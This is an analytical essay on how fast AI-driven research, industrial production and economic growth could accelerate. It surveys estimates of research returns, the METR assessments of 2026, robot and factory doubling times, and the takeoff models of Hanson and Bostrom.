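A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It means that doubling research effort brings 2.6 times as much progress, whereas growth models usually keep λ at or below 1 to allow for duplicated work. Computing power may explain part of the excess, because it grew rapidly over the same years as the number of researchers, and the estimates may attribute to researchers improvements that only larger computers made possible. Chan and colleagues warn that this would make r too high for a world in which computing power stops growing.

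Other errors could bias the estimates in the opposite direction. Most estimates of r leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as additional training on particular skills or better tools. A more capable AI may also be worth more than a larger number of weaker ones, since many mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one brilliant one. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in a field, which can bias the result either way.

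Older estimates vary just as widely. Forethought lists r values of about 1.4 for training image-recognition systems, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logical problems. After adjusting for improved capabilities and scarce computing power, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated r at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Forethought concludes that the software loop has roughly an even chance of accelerating progress by itself if regulation and other human obstacles do not interfere.

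### The 15% threshold

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use a different test, which does not require full automation. They ask whether AI progress has become self-sustaining, meaning that it would accelerate without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing hardware. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines results from many benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on the index than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.7.

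They calculate how much a one-point increase in a model's score has to raise research effort to produce the next one-point increase. Across past models, each 15% increase in training computation has added about one point. They assume that a 15% improvement in algorithms has the same effect. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so a 15% improvement in algorithms has required about 15% more research effort. The loop sustains itself if a model that scores one point higher raises research effort by more than 15%.

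Each additional point raises engineers' productivity by an estimated 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% per point (1.09^16 is roughly 4).

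Nine percent is probably an overestimate. The fourfold figure came from an informal survey, and Anthropic thinks it is somewhat too high, according to The Decoder. Research also depends on computing power, so a fourfold increase in people's productivity would increase research productivity by less than that.

But the threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. It uses 2024 figures for the growth of algorithmic efficiency, which Ho estimated in 2026 at tenfold a year. If his figure is used and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop would already sustain itself. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort has grown faster than the assumed threefold a year, each improvement has taken more effort and the threshold is higher than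 15%.

The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think that each point's contribution is rising. According to The Indian Express, the twelvefold productivity gain that Anthropic staff reported in October 2026 was double the figure they had given a few months earlier for an older model. If research productivity had really doubled, each point would have added more than 15% unless the newer model scored at least five points higher than the older one. Such polls are too weak to establish whether it did double, but they show that the comparison between 9% and 15% could quickly go out of date.

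### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test ideas by training models, so they need computing power as well as good ideas. OpenAI spent about 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A large, rapid increase in the number of AI researchers would not increase this computing power.

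How much that matters depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments. If researchers and experiments complement each other as closely as design and construction did in the earlier example of Baumol effects, an unlimited number of researchers could at most double effective research effort. If cleverer researchers can learn the same thing from fewer or smaller experiments, the limit is much higher. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this from changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

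Their data suggest that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not solve this problem by themselves. Doubling efficiency doubles the effective size of the experiments a company can run, but it also doubles the effective size of the system that the experiments have to inform, so the company can still run only as many useful experiments as before.

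Researchers do not know whether experiments must grow in this way. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest systems, but researchers already make some accurate predictions from very small models, and better methods might extend those predictions.

Some algorithms also work well only on large computers. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that algorithmic efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest systems but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the effect with an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute, T, multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithmic progress, A. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 raises capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until someone builds larger computers. In that case, automated research would produce good ideas faster than the hardware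 could use them.

### Dividing the work

In the equation used by Chan and colleagues, enough researchers could improve technology by any amount in ten minutes. Trammell (2026) argues that this is implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Engineers cannot double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, however many of them join it, because they have to identify, build and test improvements over several rounds.

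Two constraints limit how much research AI systems can do in parallel. First, some steps in training runs and experiments have to wait for earlier ones, and adding computers allows more experiments at once without making any of them faster. Second, researchers have to avoid duplicating work, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. Copies of the same AI system are more likely to duplicate work because they tend to think alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have developed quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

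Better tools can raise the number of researchers who can usefully work at the same time. An accurate simulator of the factory, for example, would let many teams test changes in parallel. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology, and the outcome depends on how fast it improves:

| Improvement in parallelization technology | Effect of automated research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort grows | The explosion proceeds as in the standard model |
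| Slower than research effort, but faster than the technology the research is improving | The explosion happens more slowly |
| Only fast enough for steady exponential growth | Progress may become faster, but it does not keep accelerating |

Past data on r cannot show which row applies. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually limited progress more than the difficulty of dividing their work, so past data are little guide to what happens when researchers become abundant. His model also produces no explosion if r is below 1, and an explosion is possible but not certain if r is above 1.

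Automation might also bring a large one-time improvement, because AI systems doing research can share code and experimental records instantly, and new copies don't need years of training. Nobody has yet measured well how many AI agents can work on a problem before additional agents mainly duplicate work. Trammell proposes testing this by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time.

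### The time each round takes

An AI system cannot help build its successor until its own training is finished. Ord uses "generation time" to mean how long one cycle of this feedback loop takes. It may be seconds for changes to the software around a model, months for a new training method, and decades for a successor to today's chip-making machines. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly unless the slower loops also advance.

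If every round of AI improvement takes at least some fixed time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round improves the system by a finite amount, so capability cannot become infinite by that date, however large the improvements are. A finite-time singularity requires rounds to get shorter quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period.

This limit also makes the tenfold pace harder to reach than it looks. At today's pace, software quality rises by about 60% in three months. At ten times that pace, it would rise about a hundredfold in the same period. If each round still took three months, every new AI system would have to use its computing power about a hundred times as efficiently as the last. Shorter rounds would each need a smaller improvement, so a company aiming for the tenfold pace would probably have to shorten its rounds too.

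Ord considers it plausible that growth would go through several phases. It would accelerate as automation shortens the rounds, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once the rounds cannot get any shorter, and finally level off as the software approaches a physical or practical limit. Even without an explosion in the mathematical sense, society could have too little time to respond, because a steady tenfold speed-up would compress a decade of progress into each year.

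He also shows that measurements over a limited period cannot confirm or exclude a singularity. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would be super-exponential, but capability would never become infinite, however long the pattern continued. An official who waited for proof of an explosion would therefore not get it in time to respond.

### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

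The work left to people limits how much partial automation can speed up research. If AI instantly completes half of a project's work and people do the rest at their old speed, the project takes half as long. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to do 90% of the work. The network model by Davidson and colleagues suggests that fast enough automation can overcome such bottlenecks, but nobody has good data on which research tasks will take longest to automate.

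AI systems' research abilities are still uneven. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Anthropic's 2025 models.

AI may improve some parts of the research process enormously and others hardly at all. Suppose a training run has two parts that use equal amounts of computation. Even if AI made one part so efficient that it needed almost no computation, the whole run would still need about half as much as before. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts,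 in which progress accelerates until AI has exhausted the easy improvements.

AI progress might speed up in only some fields. AI learns fastest when a computer can check its answers, as in programming, mathematics and optimising algorithms. It might become superhuman at these tasks while its judgement improves slowly in fields where answers are harder to check. This would still shorten the time institutions have to respond in computer security, but they would have more time in fields where testing an idea requires a physical experiment. Skill at checkable tasks might also lead to general methods, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples, that speed up progress in other fields.

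Data could be another obstacle. After 2028, the supply of text on the internet is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress. Companies increasingly train AI on its own attempts at problems with checkable answers, but nobody knows how well this method can work for other problems.

### Measurements of current progress

AI progress sped up before AI took over much of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared trends on four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration on three. It attributed the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new method like this can speed up progress without a feedback loop, so faster progress alone is weak evidence that an explosion has begun.

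If METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete keeps doubling every three months, then by mid-2028 AI systems will complete research projects that take people several months. However, as Ord notes, METR's tasks take people at most 16 hours, and METR does not consider the current test suitable for longer estimates. The measure also becomes infinite if AI completes every task of this kind without error, even if it still lacks important human abilities such as creativity.

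Measures of research automation have risen even more steeply, though most come from the companies themselves. Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work done by AI on its own, with only broad human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but says this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain.

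Workers elsewhere report smaller gains. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers typically believed AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. Some of the extra speed evidently goes into less important work, so measures of speed or code volume exaggerate the effect on research.

### Has acceleration begun?

The dispute in 2026 began with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores had risen by about 15.5 points a year. The estimate of the new rate depended heavily on one model. If the faster trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, scores rose by 28.8 points a year, 1.86 times the old rate. If it began with Opus 4.6, just before Mythos Preview, they rose by 67.4 points a year, more than four times the old rate.

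Todd concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell. Mythos Preview might have needed an unusually large increase in training computation that its developer could not repeat, and he doubted that AI had yet made researchers productive enough to cause a large acceleration.

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, answers part of this objection with data on the company's unreleased models. It estimated that progress had become about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration, and attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account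 for a rise to about 1.7 times and other causes for the rest. Lorica adds that those other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

The apparent trend depends heavily on whether internal models are included. Three of them finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that anyone who looked only at released models could reasonably have seen one jump at Mythos and no other change in the trend. Anthropic's earlier estimates were also lower, at least 1.5 times in the report on Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 times in the report on Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher than the Haiku estimate because it includes newer models.

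METR lists several reasons for doubt. The index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on tasks that are harder to check. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. METR also has little confidence in its conclusion that no major bottleneck would stop progress in the next twelve months, and its view changed several times during the assessment.

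Anthropic staff told METR that AI advances research mainly by assisting people and has made few fully autonomous contributions so far. This is hard to reconcile with the 26% figure unless the work AI completes alone is mostly routine. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said AI was speeding up the company's research but it was hard to say by how much. He also defended the decision to withhold the most informative evidence, arguing that revealing the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster.

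In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold Anthropic had set for automated research. If so, Anthropic's warning came late even though the company had access to all the data.

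Self-sustaining progress would keep getting faster, and a doubled pace alone does not show this, because a useful tool can double the speed of research once and then add little. The measured pace also provides a rough check on the equation behind the 17-month calculation. If λ is 1.40, a pace 1.9 times as fast requires only 1.6 times as much research effort, which fits the modest gains in METR's survey of technical workers. If effort had risen fourfold, as Anthropic staff reported in the spring, the same λ would imply a sevenfold pace, far above the measured one. Either the staff greatly overestimated the gain, or λ is closer to 0.5 and r may be well below 1. Delays between better research and better models could also explain part of the gap.

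METR ruled out only faster growth in *training* computation as the cause, so its findings do not settle Naam, Garicano and Imas's arguments about rising costs. Anthropic may have spent much more on running AI researchers, just as OpenAI devoted a rapidly growing share of its research computing to AI coding systems. The companies have not published what they spend on each input, so outsiders cannot tell whether AI has made research cheaper or has allowed the companies to buy much more of it.

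## How quickly better AI becomes technology, factories and output

If an AI system proposes a better battery material, chemists still have to make and test it, a manufacturer has to build a factory and find suppliers, and carmakers have to redesign their cars around the new battery. Better AI shortens the search for the material but may do little to speed up the later steps, which are each limited by different things.

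| Step | What limits its speed |
|---|---|
| Research outside AI | Experiments, trials on people, laboratory equipment |
| Production | Construction, machine tools, chips, raw materials, energy |
| Adoption by firms | Reorganising work, responsibility for mistakes, regulation |

Firms may also keep people in jobs that machines could do. Cunningham and colleagues call research automatable when AI can improve technology at least as well as human researchers at the same cost, and they note that companies might still employ people after that point because of slow adoption or regulation.

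### A century of technology in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. The argument rests on a comparison of how fast human and AI research effort are growing, and it does not require a software feedback loop.

Human research effort grows by at most 4% a year, so it doubles about every 18 years. On the trends of early 2025, software improvements let the same chips run about ten times as many equally capable copies of an AI system each year, and the number of chips available to run them grew about 2.5-fold a year. Together these trends would multiply the number of AI researchers by 25 every year, doubling it every two and a half months. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this 600 times faster than human growth, because 2,400% annual growth is 600 times 4%.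 Measured by doubling times, it is about 80 times faster.

While AI does only a small share of research, even fast growth in its contribution adds little to the total. But if AI contributes 1% as much as human researchers and its contribution grows fivefold a year, it will contribute more than they do within three years. From then on, total research effort will grow at nearly the same rate as AI's contribution.

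Technology would improve more slowly than research effort grows, because researchers duplicate one another's work and ideas get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse use Jones's research equation with economy-wide estimates of 0.75 for λ (duplication) and 2.4 for β (ideas getting harder to find). Raising the pace of progress tenfold then takes about 21.5 times as much research effort, since 21.5^0.75 is 10. To keep up that pace as ideas get harder to find, effort has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, or about 29-fold over the decade. Multiplying the two gives a total increase of about 620-fold.

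Their conservative scenario easily exceeds this. It assumes that AI matches human researchers only after companies can no longer make training runs larger, that there is no software feedback loop, and that the remaining trends slow down. Research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. They calculate that this would bring more than 300 years' worth of progress.

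The same equation shows when the progress would arrive. In the table, total research effort starts at today's level and grows fivefold a year.

| Progress at today's pace | Time after AI reaches parity |
|---|---|
| 10 years' worth | 2.2 years |
| 50 years' worth | 4.1 years |
| 100 years' worth | 5.5 years |

The second half of the century's progress takes less than a year and a half. In the first two years, progress is only about four times as fast as usual on average, so a government that judged the danger by those years would badly underestimate the next three. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that fixed delays of a few years might postpone the start of the acceleration.

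### Experiments and equipment

The calculation so far treats research as pure thinking. Real research also needs laboratories, materials, and people or robots to run experiments. Some experiments, such as a drug trial that follows patients for two years, take a long time however many researchers plan them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give thinking a weight of 70% in research and physical inputs a weight of 30%, roughly the shares of research budgets spent on labour and on everything else. If laboratories and equipment do not grow at all, the required increase in thinking rises from about 620-fold to about 7,400-fold. They assume that a 10,000-fold increase is needed, and even their conservative scenario exceeds that by a factor of a thousand.

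This adjustment is the weakest step in the argument. Under its formula, enough extra thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. If thinking and equipment instead complement each other as closely as design and construction did in the earlier Baumol example, unlimited thinking could raise effective research effort only 3.3-fold. At a λ of 0.75, progress would be about two and a half times as fast at first, but would then slow unless people built more laboratories.

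MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a less drastic limit, suggested by Trammell, on how much adding researchers speeds up progress. Researchers share out the easily divided tasks first, so each further doubling of their number adds the same amount to the pace of progress. Ten million times as many researchers would then make progress about 13 times as fast, barely enough to fit a century of progress into a decade. That figure leaves out that ideas tend to get harder to find, and they concede that the case "no longer seems clear" once this is included.

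MacAskill and Moorhouse still think a century of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not. AI systems could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work planning the most informative experiments and analysing the results, and people could move into running experiments until robots took over. In some fields, simulations or existing data could replace new experiments. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratory methods would have needed 80 years to do what AlphaFold did in one. But AlphaFold mainly predicts a protein's final shape, and laboratory experiments give more detail about properties that matter for making drugs.

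They also argue that the slowest fields do not limit average progress. Even with no advances in medicine or particle physics, enough progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could add up to a century's worth. This argument is weaker for economic output because of Baumol effects. "A century of progress" could therefore be very uneven, with software regulators facing decades of change while medicines regulators see much less.

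### How fast factories could build factories

In an industrial explosion, physical production grows faster and faster once AI and robots can build more factories, robots and chips. The speed of the explosion depends on how long the whole system, including the mines and power stations that supply it, takes to build a copy of itself.

Robots could pay for themselves quickly. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock and replacing labour worth $30 an hour would earn back its price in about six weeks. MacAskill and Moorhouse get just under six months for a $100,000 robot, with more cautious assumptions about its work. These figures use today's wages, which would fall as robots became common. Building more robots would also require factories, metals and electricity.

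Factories multiply more slowly. In an illustration by MacAskill and Moorhouse, automated factories can build an equal number of new factories in two years, and three quarters of them are used for this. The number of factories therefore grows by 75% every two years, which means it doubles about every two and a half years.

Binder started with official US data on what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. He added the equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out, replaced workers with robots and computers in the model, and calculated how fast the economy could grow if it reinvested everything it produced. He estimated that output would double roughly every year without any new technology. According to his longer analysis, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reached a similar figure in 2025.

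Today's economy grows much more slowly because it consumes about four fifths of its output and spends most of the rest replacing worn-out equipment. Even after robots ended the shortage of workers, industry would need time to shift from consumer goods to machine tools and robots, which it now makes in small numbers. Binder therefore expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time and about two years to double again.

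| Stage or assumption | Estimated doubling time |
|---|---|
| Building up robots and heavy industry | About 4 years for electricity, then 2 |
| Mature automated economy that reinvests everything | About 1 year |
| The same economy reinvesting half its output | 20 months |
| The same economy without fossil fuels | Closer to 2 years than 1 |
| Peak growth with much more advanced technology | Perhaps days or weeks |

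The last row is much more speculative than the others. MacAskill and Moorhouse base it partly on fruit flies, which can double their total mass in less than a week. Fruit flies show that complex machinery can reproduce quickly, but an industrial economy also has to build power stations and make computer chips.

Construction delays slow growth most when growth is fast. Factories usually take one or two years to build, and in an economy that doubles every ten months, a two-year project ties up materials while output doubles more than twice. Builders can partly make up for this by starting more projects at once. Binder finds that even with these delays, the economy would double in well under two years. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* reports that Chinese companies usually build factories in 10 to 12 months and sometimes in six to nine, while most Western countries take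 two years or more. Based on wartime production surges, Epoch AI estimates that output of established types of robot could double every 10 to 16 months.

### Energy, materials and chips

Energy and materials would probably not stop the first few doublings. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that solar panels on less than 2% of the oceans could supply a hundred times today's energy use. That is still about 7 million square kilometres, nearly the area of Australia.

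Those panels would need about 20 billion tons of copper at the rate solar plants use it now. Known reserves and estimated resources total only 6.6 billion tons, enough for about five doublings of energy use. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect better mining of poor ores, more efficient designs or substitutes to make up the shortfall. In an economy that doubled every year, these would have to be ready within about five years.

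Oil would run short sooner. Binder calculates that building the equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. Even large increases in the cost of mining other minerals have little effect on growth, because mining makes up only about 1% of output.

Chips may be a tighter limit. A reader commenting on Binder's analysis argued that even huge spending might not quickly expand an industry as complex as advanced chip-making. Binder replied that chips make up a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, but said he had not studied this bottleneck in detail. His tables group many products together, so they might not show a shortage of one specialised machine.

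All these estimates assume that AI and robots can do the necessary work. Binder says current systems are not close to this, and that he has failed to automate his own job. An Effective Altruism Forum note introducing the podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) objects that Binder's calculations show that an industrial explosion is possible but give little evidence of how likely it is.

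Binder offers a partial answer to the problem of tasks that machines cannot do. If people had to do one task in twenty, workers from the other tasks could move into it, and production could grow twentyfold, or more than four doublings, before it needed more workers. But this works only if the displaced workers can learn the remaining task, which may be difficult if it requires years of training.

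### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread much as earlier technologies did. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, predicts that economic and social change will happen "on the timescale of decades". Even if AI improves quickly, they argue, people and institutions limit how fast new capabilities can be turned into products and how fast organisations learn to use those products well.

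Electricity is their main historical example. Many factory owners first replaced a steam engine with an electric motor and left the rest of the factory alone. The large gains came decades later, after owners put small motors on individual machines and rearranged production around them. In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan adds that slow adoption can hold back the technology, because AI has to learn some skills from real-world experience. Self-driving cars took decades to develop partly for this reason.

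Many people can use a technology without using it for much of their work. Narayanan cites an estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Labour productivity rose by 0.125% to 0.875% as a result, which implies that AI raised output in those hours by about a quarter. Even if AI had doubled output in those hours, the total gain would have been at most 3.5%. The estimate predates the latest AI agents, which can work for hours without help.

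Firms have also adopted AI gradually. Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr said in a 2026 speech that 17% of American businesses were using AI in December 2025. He thought AI might still be adopted much faster than earlier technologies of similar importance, which would leave workers and businesses less time to adapt.

The best evidence for the slow view comes from software engineering, where AI is especially capable and few regulations limit its use. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, cite a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents led to an eightfold increase in lines of code but only 30% more releases. They explain the difference by dividing the work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it, which includes testing the product and taking responsibility for it. AI has made building much faster, but people still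 do most of the rest.

Older surveys found that programmers spent between 9% and 61% of their time writing code. If AI made coding instant and changed nothing else, they would work 1.1 to 2.6 times as fast. The 30% increase in releases would fit this calculation if coding had taken about 23% of their time. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that even perfect coding systems would now change little.

Jobs have changed slowly too. Research by Federal Reserve economists found that employment of software engineers was still growing, though about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. In New York, where companies must say whether AI contributed to mass layoffs, companies attributed only 46 of about 25,000 job losses to it. Layoffs probably understate the effect, because firms that need fewer people usually cut hiring before they dismiss anyone.

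If the slow view is right, governments have decades to respond to most economic effects and can learn from early problems. According to a review in the law journal Jotwell, Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that new laws against the catastrophic harms of future AI would be premature, because legislators would aim at the wrong targets. This reasoning does not apply to every harm, because a criminal who uses AI to break into computers does not have to wait for most businesses to reorganise.

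### AI workers instead of tools

The software evidence covers AI that people direct and check, so it can't show how quickly firms would adopt AI that could also decide what to build and test the result. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that some researchers expect "drop-in remote workers", AI systems that could take over a remote employee's job without changes to the job. It says forecasts about work differ widely, partly because nobody knows how well AI will replace people or how fast it will spread.

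Binder thinks such systems would spread more like newly arrived skilled workers than like cars or trains. Cars required roads, fuel stations and new habits, but a firm already knows how to give a task to an employee, so it might need to change much less to give the same task to an AI worker. He also notes that people have adopted generative AI faster than they did personal computers or the internet.

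His comparison addresses only the part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about electric factories. A firm that hires a thousand skilled workers still has to decide what they should do and answer for their mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep these roles even as AI improves, since a firm gains no advantage from handing decisions to AI when every other firm can do the same. They also argue that societies can use laws and norms to keep people accountable, so their forecast depends partly on political choices. Competition could weaken those laws and norms if firms without human supervision were much cheaper and reliable enough for their customers.

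Binder calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error", because experts disagree by decades about when sufficiently capable AI will arrive. But a few years can matter a great deal to governments. If a safety rule takes five years to come into force, a five-year delay in adoption would give it time to do so.

### Months for capability, years for output

AI capability and economic output could double at very different speeds even if both fast forecasts are right. Binder expects electricity generation to take four years to double for the first time. If the length of tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every three months, it would double 16 times in those four years, making the tasks about 65,000 times as long. That would not make AI 65,000 times as useful, and official statistics could still show an economy only modestly larger.

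The doubling times that matter for policy therefore range from months to decades:

| Policy problem | Speed that matters most | Plausible doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted hacking | AI capability | Months |
| Design of new weapons | Research outside AI | Months to years, depending on experiments |
| Job losses and retraining | Adoption by firms | Years to decades |
| Arms production, energy and land use | Factories and robots | About four years at first, then one or two |

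Weapons can fall into more than one row. AI might design a new drone in weeks, but an army needs factories to make a million of them. Export controls on machine tools could slow the production of drones, but they would do little against a cyberweapon that anyone can copy.

An industrial explosion could also change the balance of power between countries before either side had invented anything new. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that authoritarian governments might gain an advantage by reinvesting more of their output. Suppose two countries start with automated economies of equal size. One reinvests all its output and doubles it every year, while the other reinvests half and doubles it every 20 months. After five years, the first country's output has grown 32-fold and the second's eightfold. If they spent those five years negotiating an arms agreement, one side would be able to produce four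 times as much as the other by the time the agreement began.

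## Takeoff scenarios and what forecasters expect

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from a stated lower level of capability or economic effect to a stated much higher one. Authors choose different levels and measure different things. AI capability could double in months while output takes years to double, so two forecasters who expect the same future can disagree about whether it will arrive quickly if one measures capability and the other measures output. Authors also label speeds differently, so a rise that lasts three months is a "fast" takeoff in one paper and a "moderate" one in another.

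### Growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson began with economic history instead of AI. His 1998 paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, combines estimates of population and output going back two million years and describes them as a series of growth modes, each with its own steady doubling time. World output doubled about every 230,000 years when people lived by hunting, about every 900 years under farming and about every 15 years under industry.

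In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson expects that another change of growth mode, if it resembled the earlier ones, would make growth 60 to 250 times as fast, with output doubling every week to every month. If the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would begin to double yearly within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth. In the two years after that, it might grow a millionfold.

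A government would therefore have about three years between the first warning and yearly doubling, and statisticians could hardly distinguish that warning from an ordinary good year. In the transition Hanson simulated in the earlier paper, the growth rate rises by 6% in the first noticeable year, for example from 4% to 4.24%.

The forecast doubling time of a week to a month is much less certain than it looks. If output now doubles every 15 years, growth 60 to 250 times as fast gives a doubling time of three weeks to three months. The week-to-month range fits a doubling time of 6.3 years, which comes from Hanson's preferred version of the model. In that version, the economy is still slowly shifting to its full industrial speed, and the next mode doubles every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Another version, which adds four exponential curves, fits the historical data almost as well, with an average error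 of 1.8% instead of 1.7%, but its estimates for the next doubling time range from under three weeks to four years.

Hanson also ran the one test he could on both versions, using data up to 1900 to predict how much world output would grow by 2000. The simple sum predicted 35-fold growth, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred version, which produced the two-week doubling time, predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the full shift to industry 40 years later than the complete data indicate.

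Economic history also allows other readings. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, lists the economy's doublings. The first after the year 0 took about 1,000 years and the one that ended in 1975 took 15, but later ones have taken 20 years or more. That looks like a long acceleration followed by a pause, with no clear steps between modes. A researcher who has modelled the same history wrote in the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity* that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may add little to verbal argument. The philosopher Nick Bostrom mentions the growth modes at the start of his book on superintelligence but places little weight on them in *Past developments and present capabilities*. By December 2000, Hanson himself wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode, with a doubling time of days (Hanson 2000).

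His account of the cause is that, as in the growth models, firms could build labour once machines did most mental work about as well as people, and its cost would fall as computers got cheaper. This does not depend on the historical pattern or require machines more intelligent than people. The IEEE Spectrum article adds that organisations would hand decisions to fast machine minds, and that slow human committees and regulators would lose influence, leaving them less power to respond as well as less time.

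### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) measures takeoff by capability, from a machine about as intelligent as a person to superintelligence, which far exceeds people in almost every field. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* gives the durations of his three classes of takeoff. Bostrom thought each class would allow different responses.

| Takeoff | Duration | Responses Bostrom thought possible |
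|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Try different solutions in turn, train experts, negotiate treaties, build new institutions |
| Moderate | Months or years | Use existing laws and systems, with too little time to build new ones |
| Fast | Minutes to days | Carry out plans made beforehand |

*Superintelligence* (2020), a blog's summary of a chapter by Nick Bostrom, quotes his warning about a fast takeoff: "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." A safety rule that takes five years to put in place would be ready in time only in a slow takeoff or one of the longest moderate ones.

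Bostrom explained the speed of takeoff with a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people and machines put into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If effort doubles while improvement becomes 50% harder, progress speeds up by a third. Bostrom expected effort to rise steeply once a promising project attracted money and the system began to improve itself. He also thought recalcitrance might be low around the human level, because a machine that could read like a person could quickly absorb the internet's contents, and its owners could buy it more hardware.

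Members of the reading group found this part of the argument weak. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 6*, one member objected that developers would use up such easy improvements on the way to human level, leaving few for afterwards. Events have mostly supported this objection, since AI companies already train their models on much of the internet's text and on some of the world's largest computers, while those models still fall short of people at some tasks.

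Another member defended Bostrom with an argument that holds even if the easy improvements have already been made. Suppose a machine already reads faster and remembers more than any person and lacks only good judgement. Once its judgement reaches human level, it is more capable than people overall. Takeoff in Bostrom's sense would then be very short, but it would follow a long period in which anyone could watch the machine improve. An institution that waited for human-level AI before responding would lose most of the time it had to prepare.

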